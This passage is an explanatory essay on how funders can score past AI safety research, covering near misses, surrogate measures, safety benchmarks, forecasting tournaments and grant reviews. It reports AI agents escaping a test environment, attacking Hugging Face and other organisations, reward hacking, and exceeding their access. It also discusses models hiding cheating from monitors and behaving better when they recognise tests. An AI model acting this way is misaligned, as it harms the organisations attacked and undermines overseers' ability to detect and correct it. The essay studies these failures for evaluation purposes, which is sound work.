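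The barriers may also fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is capable enough to defeat all three, and that otherwise it can defeat none. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time, but the chance that all three fail is now also 10%, 100 times the earlier figure. Hunter faced a milder version of this problem, since storm debris could clog both of the plant's strainers at once. He estimated how often that happens from data on failures with environmental causes. But an AI agent, unlike a strainer, might look for ways around the operators.

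Each new AI system may also have abilities its predecessor lacked, so failure rates go out of date quickly. Incident reports are less complete too. OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face attack alongside reports from two independent research firms, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company still had not disclosed everything. For now, the nuclear method can help an evaluator list which barriers failed and which held, but any probability of catastrophe she assigns to an AI incident will be mostly opinion.

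### How a near miss can look like a success

Without a model, people have to interpret a near miss for themselves. An article on the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of how the nearby trees happen to stand. The owner could conclude that mudslides are a serious danger there, or that the house is safe.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that organisations often treat a near miss as a success and feel safer, although only chance prevented a failure. In one experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to keep driving in dangerous weather. Everyone saw the same data on how likely the rover was to fail, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to take more risk.

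How a near miss is described can reverse this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used stories about a hurricane threatening a home, a cruise in the hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened, for example because a tree had crushed a neighbour's car, took more. The pattern also appeared among people who had experienced such hazards.

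Participants in the rover experiment knew the odds, as did those in Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment, so luck on earlier missions gave them no good reason to expect a better result. But survival can be fair evidence of safety when nobody knows the odds.

A sceptic of AI safety research may describe an AI incident as proof that existing controls work, since no catastrophe followed. A supporter may describe the same incident as a near-catastrophe, although several further steps would have been needed to cause one. An evaluator is less likely to be misled by either description if she first lists what went wrong, what prevented a worse outcome and how much of that prevention was luck.

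### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and other organisations after leaving an environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI says a highly capable internal research model was the main cause. The agents had reduced safeguards, and their actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems.

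Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. OpenAI staff traced it to the agents but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Dillon and Tinsley's work suggests that they may have decided this because nothing serious had happened by then. The alert may look more alarming now than it did in June because we know what followed. A record of how many similar alerts had been harmless would help show whether the decision was poor or just unlucky.

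These incidents support some of the claims behind past priorities more than others, and they strongly support the claim that the failures would occur. The agents in July were apparently trying to cheat on their tests, which is a form of reward hacking. Another of these failures is a system's escape from a test environment, which people who favoured research on containment and monitoring had long worried about. Three companies have made similar admissions, so a fault peculiar to OpenAI is a less likely explanation. But the companies use similar training methods, so these are not three independent confirmations. OpenAI's tests also gave its agents reason to attack computer systems, so the results may be less informative about how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

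The evidence on whether research has produced usable remedies is mixed. The alert of 27 June shows that monitoring could detect the problem before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has admitted that early signs could have prompted an earlier response. Monitoring reduces harm only if people act on the alerts. Because safeguards were reduced, the July attack was not a fair test of OpenAI's full protections. The incidents also don't show whether particular grants sped up any remedy, or whether research that improved monitoring also made agents more useful and encouraged companies to deploy them sooner.

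The largest gap is between an intrusion and a catastrophe. The July agents pursued an aim nobody had given them and gained access to other people's systems, both of which are steps in several threat models. Their intrusion did not become permanent and caused no society-wide harm.

Suppose someone is 20% confident that such failures will grow into a catastrophe unless researchers find better remedies. She thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing an incident like July's by now if that is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her confidence should rise to about 27%. Someone who thought such incidents were almost certain either way should hardly change their mind.

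Incidents in which AI agents misbehave openly could lower the estimated risk under some threat models. If the main fear is an AI that behaves perfectly until it is strong enough to take over, agents that misbehave openly while people can still stop them are better news than agents that hide their aims, because developers can learn from failures they see early. An evaluator therefore has to say which route to catastrophe she has in mind before she counts an incident in favour of a past priority.

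### The heart drugs that improved the wrong measure

Incidents are too rare and irregular to guide everyday research, so researchers mostly judge their progress by surrogate measures. Medicine has long experience with these, including one disastrous failure.

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors assumed that these drugs would also save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this assumption. It first gave patients the drugs to find those who responded. It then randomly assigned these patients to keep taking a drug that had suppressed their extra beats or to take a placebo.

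In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had improved the surrogate measure. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 patients on the placebo (3.5%).

Frequent extra beats did predict death, but that alone didn't make them a good surrogate. They could be a sign of a damaged heart without being what kills the patient, and a drug that suppresses them can also disturb the heart in other ways. The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a stricter standard in 1989. Once we know a patient's surrogate measure, knowing which treatment the patient received should not change our estimate of the outcome:

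*P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)*

The heart drugs failed this standard because they affected survival in ways that the count of extra beats did not capture. An AI safety technique could fail it too, for example if training against a monitor taught a model to hide its cheating. The rate of detected cheating would fall while the danger stayed the same or grew.

Medical researchers discovered their mistake about a surrogate measure by counting deaths. AI researchers have no catastrophes to check a surrogate against, so the best they can do is check it against something closer to the danger, such as performance on a realistic safety task.

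### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind made such a check in 2025 on sparse autoencoders, which were then among the most popular tools for studying the inside of language models. While a model processes text, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers. One number can contribute to many unrelated concepts, which makes the list very hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that tries to translate it:

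1. It converts the list into a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at any time.
2. It uses the active features to reconstruct the original list as closely as it can.
3. Training rewards it for an accurate reconstruction and penalises it for using many features at once.

In simplified form, training minimises this quantity, where *λ* sets the price of using more features:

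*reconstruction error + λ × feature activity*

Many features match something people recognise, such as a city or a programming error. Researchers hoped to eventually use such features to find dangerous intentions inside a model. Meanwhile, they judged progress by how accurate the reconstructions were, how few features each reconstruction needed, and how easily people could interpret the features. All three measures are surrogates for usefulness in safety work.

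*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with disguises unlike any in the training examples. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and needs no features.

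| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's own numbers | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar disguises |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar examples, clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Autoencoder with extra training on chat data | Closed only about half the gap to the linear probe |

A linear probe on the reconstructed numbers also did worse than one on the originals, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded information that mattered for the task. The team decided to put less work into the method but did not call it useless. The features had, for instance, helped the researchers notice misleading patterns in their data.

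*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 classification datasets, including cases with little data or unreliable labels, so its findings are less likely to reflect an unlucky choice of task than a result from a single task. Autoencoders sometimes did better than ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

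Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) later narrowed the verdict, arguing in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers have already named. Researchers who have examples of harmful requests can train a probe on them. If they don't yet know what is wrong with a model, they have no examples to train on, and a sparse autoencoder's list of features may suggest where to look.

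An experiment at Anthropic gives this some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. But those teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show that they needed autoencoders. Google DeepMind itself released a new collection of sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

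The 2025 tests therefore weaken the claim that research on sparse autoencoders would produce a better detector for known dangers, but they do not refute the claim that it would help people discover unknown ones. They also can't show that funders were wrong to back the method in 2023, when its early results looked promising and few people had compared it with simpler tools on practical tasks. Critics could fairly fault a funder for not asking for that comparison, since it was cheap and could be done without waiting for a catastrophe.

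### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

A test of practical usefulness can still mislead if scores on it would have risen without any safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities.
2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the weighted combination that captured most of the differences between models. It accounted for about three quarters of the variation.
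3. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed the capability score, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Scores on several well-known safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. The correlation was around 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgment, and for a version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve both scores just by building a more capable model. Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress in safety.

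Social bias scores, by contrast, had a much weaker link with capability. More capable models had more knowledge relevant to dangerous weapons, which is worse for safety. The choice of formula also mattered, since one common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy followed capability closely and another did not.

An evaluator can use this result to adjust a claim of progress. Suppose a benchmark score usually rises by 0.8 points for each extra point of capability. A new model is 20 points more capable than the last and scores 78, up from 60. The capability gain predicts 16 of the 18 extra points. The other two might be due to safety research, or they might be noise.

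If more capable models really do give fewer false answers, their users are better off, even if the improvement is highly correlated with capability. The correlation mainly weakens the claim that safety research deserves the credit. But the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so some of the gain that the adjustment attributes to capability could be the result of safety work.

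Ren and colleagues recommended that developers of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability, and design tests whose scores do not rise automatically with it. Several of them took part in a later attempt, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. It establishes what a model believes by questioning it under neutral conditions, then pressures it to say something else. A model that sticks to its belief counts as honest, even if the belief is mistaken. More capable models were more accurate on this test but not more honest. In 2026, AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, which suggests that tests of cheating can also measure something other than general ability.

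Independence from capability does not make a benchmark valid, though. A test of how often a model uses the letter "e" might be independent of capability, but it would have nothing to do with safety. A useful benchmark also has to predict how a model behaves outside the test, which is harder if the model can recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves in real use, and a funder who relies on the score will give the research behind it too much credit.

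## Scoring by short-range forecasts and by agreement among judges

If nobody can check whether a line of research made a catastrophe less likely, a funder can still try to find out whose opinion about it to trust. It can score judges on related questions that resolve within a few years, such as how fast AI will improve, or on how well they predict one another's answers.

### The Brier score

The usual grade for a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no:

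*Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²*

Suppose a judge says there is an 80% chance that a new AI model will cheat on a particular test. She scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it cheats and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Exaggerating her confidence worsens the judge's expected score. If she believes 80% and says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If she says 100% to look decisive, it rises to 0.20.

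A good score can simply mean that the questions were easy. Someone who gives each of 100 disasters a 1% chance will score 0.0001 if none of them happens, even without knowing anything about them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a score means little until we compare it with the scores of groups whose ability we roughly know. The forecasting site GJ Open does this by ranking people on how much more accurate they were than the crowd, as its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains.

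### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 participants were experts in these fields or "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events over short periods. The institute wanted to know whether the two groups could change each other's minds, and whether people who were more accurate on short-range questions tended to hold a particular view of long-range risk.

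Answering the second question required results, and by mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
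| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat the Olympiad result as a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. The experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, which is hardly better.

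The experts did better on AI because they expected more change, but the same expectation made their forecasts worse elsewhere. They predicted that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People can score well on such questions by expecting nothing unusual, so the scores are a poor test of who would notice an unusual danger.

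The institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk. This rules out a strong link, but not a modest one. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and some view of the risk would appear as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a study of 169 people.

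People who disagree about long-term AI risk may also make similar short-range forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If worried and unworried people expect much the same thing by 2025, what happens by then can't show who is right about 2100. Four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, didn't bring the two sides much closer.

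The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In odds, these figures differ by a factor of about 208. If each answer were three times as probable on one side's view as on the other's, it would take nearly five independent answers, all favouring the same side, to move one group to the other's starting estimate.

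### Experts and AI progress in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks, though the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

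The evaluator METR uses more than a handful of problems to estimate the longest software tasks an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. With more than seven months left in the year, both medians were likely to prove too low.

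On one of these questions, the superforecasters, who had been more cautious than the experts in 2022, now expected faster progress. Their median date for a model that could complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. A funder that had decided after the tournament to trust experts over superforecasters on AI would have picked the slower forecast.

The ranking of the two groups has varied before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, which was far too low. In the follow-up for 2023, AI experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did.

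### Does forecasting skill carry over to judging research?

Using these scores to choose advisers assumes that people who forecast AI's abilities well are also good at judging which research will make it safer. Someone who can predict what AI will be able to do does have an advantage in judging whether a failure such as reward hacking will occur. But she also has to judge whether a remedy will work, whether companies will use it, and what would have happened without it. Dario Amodei was largely right around 2018 about the importance of computing power, but people still dispute whether building larger language models for the sake of safety research was wise.

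Suppose the correlation between forecasting skill and skill at judging research is 0.3. People one standard deviation above average in forecasting skill would then be, on average, only 0.3 standard deviations above average at judging research. If luck explains three quarters of the variation in forecasting scores, as in the earlier example, people whose scores are one standard deviation above average would be, on average, just 0.15 standard deviations above average at judging research.

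Nobody knows how closely skill at forecasting correlates with skill at judging research. To measure the correlation, we would need scores for people's judgments of research, and a funder would turn to forecasting because it lacks them. Forecasts of research results, collected before a project begins, are closer to judging research, but a project can produce the expected result and still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

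Short-range scores are more useful for ruling people out. Someone who can't beat the general public on questions about AI probably hasn't studied the subject or doesn't handle probabilities well. Among people who pass that test, the tournament gives little reason to prefer those with the best scores.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward careful answers to questions that will never resolve. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into separate teams. Each person wins more money the closer her answer is to the other team's median.

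A funder could use this method to estimate the effect of research. It would ask forecasters for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, first as things stand and then if spending on monitoring doubled immediately and everything else stayed the same. The difference is the estimated effect of the extra spending. The question should include "immediately" because a forecaster might otherwise assume that spending would double only if AI had started to look more dangerous, and so give a higher probability of catastrophe. Karger and colleagues say the method can also handle alternative histories. A funder could ask judges how AI would have developed if nobody had worked on RLHF in 2017.

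If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best way to match them should be to work out the most accurate answer, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains. But people could also match by all being lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could each say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone.

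Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one when Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know that someone like her is taking part, the prize is worth the effort, and all three believe that careful work will lead everyone to the same answer.

Judges of AI risk are unlikely to believe that. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, a judge who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from others. Suppose she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, expects the other team to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She will report

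*(20% + 3 × 2%) ÷ 4 = 6.5%*

Karger and colleagues reply that judges with strong records have less reason to expect bias from one another. But experts and superforecasters have disagreed widely about AI risk, so a worried expert facing a panel of superforecasters has good reason to give a lower estimate than she believes.

A judge may also leave out something she knows because she thinks the other team doesn't know it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Collusion is another danger, but organisers can make it harder by keeping the teams anonymous.

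Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon resolve, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third only by chance. The table gives each group's median error on a scale where lower is better and one unit is a standard deviation in the third group.

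| What earned a prize | Error of the central estimates | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Prizes for matching the panel worked as well as prizes for accuracy on the first measure and slightly less well on the second. But the superforecasters on the panel could win prizes for accuracy themselves, so the people trying to match them had a target tied to real events, a tie that is missing when a question never resolves.

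Another study came closer to the problem funders face. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Both thought that combining masks with a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders.

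Karger and colleagues also later asked the forecasters in an anonymous survey whether they had been honest. Of the 19 who completed it, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a later proposal by the same group, extends reciprocal scoring to estimates of how much different measures would reduce existential risk. These estimates are close to judgments of relevance.

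The institute already asks its panel some questions that opinion will settle. For example, panelists estimate the probability that most of them will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert's estimate is 80%. Such answers are easy to misread. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, noted that people had predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for AI progress, but the report presented these predictions as the scenarios' probabilities. Someone who expects 30% of panelists to choose the slow scenario may not think it has a 30% chance of happening. The institute had already agreed to correct a related problem in how it presented these results.

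### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring gives judges a reason to hide unpopular opinions. In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec published a method that can reward such opinions instead, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each judge answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer then earns an information score:

*information score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)*

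Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of judges say that a line of research reduced the risk of a catastrophe, and the average prediction was 20%. "Yes" scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or 0.41. The other 70% said "no", against a predicted 80%, so "no" scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or −0.13. The minority answer therefore scores higher. Judges also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

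Honesty pays because people who hold an opinion have evidence that others hold it too. Suppose all the judges start out thinking that the share who privately believe "yes" is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. A judge who finds that she believes "yes" herself now thinks the 40% figure is more likely, and expects 34% of the group to agree with her. One who believes "no" expects only 22% to say "yes". If everyone else is honest, their expected information scores are:

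| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes "yes" | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Believes "no" | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Each judge does best by telling the truth if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided, treats their own opinion as evidence about other people's, and expects the others to be honest. The group must also be large enough that no single answer noticeably changes the result.

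Some of these conditions are doubtful for AI safety, where a few dozen specialists may already know one another's views. But the tournament offers some support for the idea that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Prelec's method needs errors in this direction, although wishful thinking could also produce them.

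According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 experiment by Frank and others showed that the method made people more honest in online surveys. But an honest answer can still be wrong, and the experiment doesn't show that honest judges are any better at evaluating research.

### Errors that everyone shares

The main objection to both methods is that neither can correct an error the whole group makes. The COVID-19 forecasters agreed closely about which policies were best, but their pooled median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was 280,000, while the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Their range for 2020 allowed for a total that high, but because the prize was for matching the other team, forecasters had no incentive to question a belief both teams shared.

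A funder could easily mistake agreement among judges for accuracy when the judges share a source of error. Suppose each judge's estimate of how much a research programme reduces risk contains two errors. One is typically ten percentage points and comes from papers that all the judges have read. The other is typically 20 points and is independent for each judge. Averaging the estimates of a team of 25 reduces the independent error to 20 ÷ √25, or four points, but leaves the shared error at ten. Two such teams that have read the same papers will typically be within about six points of each other, while each is wrong by about 11.

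The truth serum has the same weakness. Suppose 95% of judges wrongly say "yes" when asked whether a research line reduced risk, and the average prediction was that 90% would say so. They each score ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90), or 0.05, while the 5% who correctly say "no" score ln(0.05 ÷ 0.10), or −0.69.

Prelec and two colleagues argued in 2017 that comparing people's answers with their predictions of others' answers can sometimes reveal when a majority is wrong. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than people predicted. This helps when a minority knows the truth and realises that most people don't. It wouldn't have helped to forecast AI's progress in mathematics if hardly anyone expected it, and it can't reveal a threat model that nobody has thought of.

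Defenders can reply that these methods improve on asking experts for opinions with nothing at stake. In the 2021 experiment, people with a reason to match a good panel were more accurate than people whose prizes depended on luck. A researcher who wants another grant may hesitate to call a funder's favourite programme useless. An anonymous truth-serum survey gives her some reason to be candid, especially if she suspects many colleagues privately agree.

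The methods also record where judges disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median hides the differences between experts. Suppose the median judge on each of two panels thinks a research line has a 10% chance of having reduced the risk. Everyone on the first panel says between 8% and 12%, while just over half of the second panel say 10% or less and the rest say 60%. A funder would have good reason to ask the second panel what its members disagree about.

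## Standards for a score that can guide present funding

Funders usually score past grants to make better ones in the future. A score can help only if it measures something that persists, such as a method of choosing grants, a type of project or a judge's skill, and if it could change a decision.

To test for persistence, a funder can split its record into an earlier and a later half. If scores vary by about the same amount in both halves, a simple rule gives the lead to expect in future:

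*expected future lead = correlation between the two halves × past lead*

Suppose one of a foundation's 12 grant-makers has a success rate 20 points above average. If the correlation between past and future success rates is 0.2, her expected lead next time is only four points. Over 50 grants a year, that is two extra successes annually, so the foundation shouldn't spend more on the evaluation than those successes are worth to it over the years she stays. A correlation calculated from 12 people is also very uncertain.

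If the foundation will divide its budget equally among the grant-makers regardless of the scores, even a perfect evaluation won't improve its grants. The foundation may still have other uses for the evaluation, such as telling donors what their money did.

### Nine standards and their costs

| Standard | Error it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A dated record of the judgment and its reasons | People misremember what they expected | Staff time, and embarrassment if the record gets out |
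| A complete list of cases, fixed before anyone checks the results | Failures vanish from the record | Tracing forgotten projects |
| Separate grades for the component claims | Proof that a failure occurs earns credit for an untested route to catastrophe | No single headline figure |
| Raters who see the original case before the outcome | Hindsight bias and outcome bias | Preparing the files |
| Scores under several threat models | The verdict depends on whichever danger worries people today | More work, and disputes about which models to include |
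| A range for the counterfactual, including harm | Funders take credit for what others would have done, and ignore damage | Ranges that may be too wide to settle anything |
| Comparison with a simple alternative allocation | An easy set of projects looks like skilful selection | Following projects that the funder did not choose |
| A stated date for scoring, and another for rescoring | Late successes count as failures, or failures stay "promising" forever | Slow answers |
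| "Cannot be scored" as a permitted grade | Guesses look like measurements | Evaluators may overuse it |

A funder can adopt most of these standards years after making a grant, but it can't go back and create the dated record. That record is much more useful if it contains probabilities. For a grant on monitoring AI agents, a grant-maker could write:

- 60% that the monitor catches at least half of the cheating in a new set of tests by the end of 2027
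- 30% that a leading developer says it uses the monitor by the end of 2028
- 50% that an unconnected team publishes an equally good monitor by then
- 20% that someone shows a model learning to evade the monitor

These forecasts cover parts of the claims about usable results, adoption, the counterfactual and side effects. They also ease the shortage of cases, since it takes about 150 grants to tell a good selector from a poor one by counting winners. Forecasts about the same grant tend to be right or wrong together, so they are worth less than the same number of independent ones:

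*equivalent independent forecasts = g × f ÷ [1 + (f − 1) × ρ]*

Here *g* is the number of grants, *f* is the number of forecasts for each, and *ρ* is the typical correlation between the errors of two forecasts about the same grant. With 40 grants, four forecasts each and a correlation of 0.3, the 160 forecasts carry about as much information as 84 independent ones. Their accuracy shows how well a grant-maker understands her projects, but not whether the projects made a catastrophe less likely.

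To keep the outcome from influencing the raters, an evaluator could work as follows:

1. An assistant collects accepted and rejected applications, and removes the funder's decision and everything written after it.
2. Raters grade the case for each project and estimate the probability of each component claim.
3. They then learn what happened and grade the results separately.

This works for obscure projects. No AI researcher in 2026 can forget ChatGPT, so raters of famous cases have to correct for hindsight instead.

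A funder's success rate also needs a comparison, because it depends on the quality of the applications as well as the funder's choices. A funder could get part of this comparison by using a lottery to choose which borderline applications to fund. If it also followed the applicants who lost, it would learn how many of them found money elsewhere and did the same work.

An evaluator who grades a case "cannot be scored" should say what evidence is missing and publish how often she uses that grade. Otherwise she could use it to hide embarrassing cases.

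### What became of 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund pays for projects that its managers think will improve humanity's long-term prospects, many of them about AI. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* includes grants for a research assistant for role-playing exercises on AI strategy, a biosecurity summit and a two-year research post in psychology.

In 2021, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reviewed 23 grants from two consecutive rounds, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review.

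| Verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose stated in the fund's published reasons, or something similarly valuable. One grant of $39,000 went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant "more successful than expected", but said its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain.

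So "successful" meant roughly that a project had delivered what the fund paid for, not that it had reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The verdicts also depend on the fund's expectations, and if those were low, a project could exceed them with modest results.

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with very little information also did, the figure would be 74%. Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. With those included, the possible range is 39% to 79%. He wrote of a success rate of 30 to 40%, perhaps because he had a stricter definition in mind.

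He was right to put the six grants in their own category. He searched Google and two online forums only briefly, and at first he was inclined to treat a lack of results as failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find.

The review's most useful finding for a present funder is that applicants who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. Because the finding concerns a type of applicant, it could hold for future grants, and a funder could act on it. But it rests on one person's reading of a small group, and experienced people may only appear to do better because they leave more traces online. Following it strictly would also favour applicants who could afford to start without pay. Readers warned that the fund had changed a lot by 2021, which is another reason to test the finding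 on later grants.

Sempere had a dated record of the fund's reasons because the fund published them, although some are hard to grade. In the April 2019 announcement, for example, one reason for a grant is that several people the fund trusted had recommended the applicant. An evaluator can't check this against the grant's result unless she knows what those people expected.

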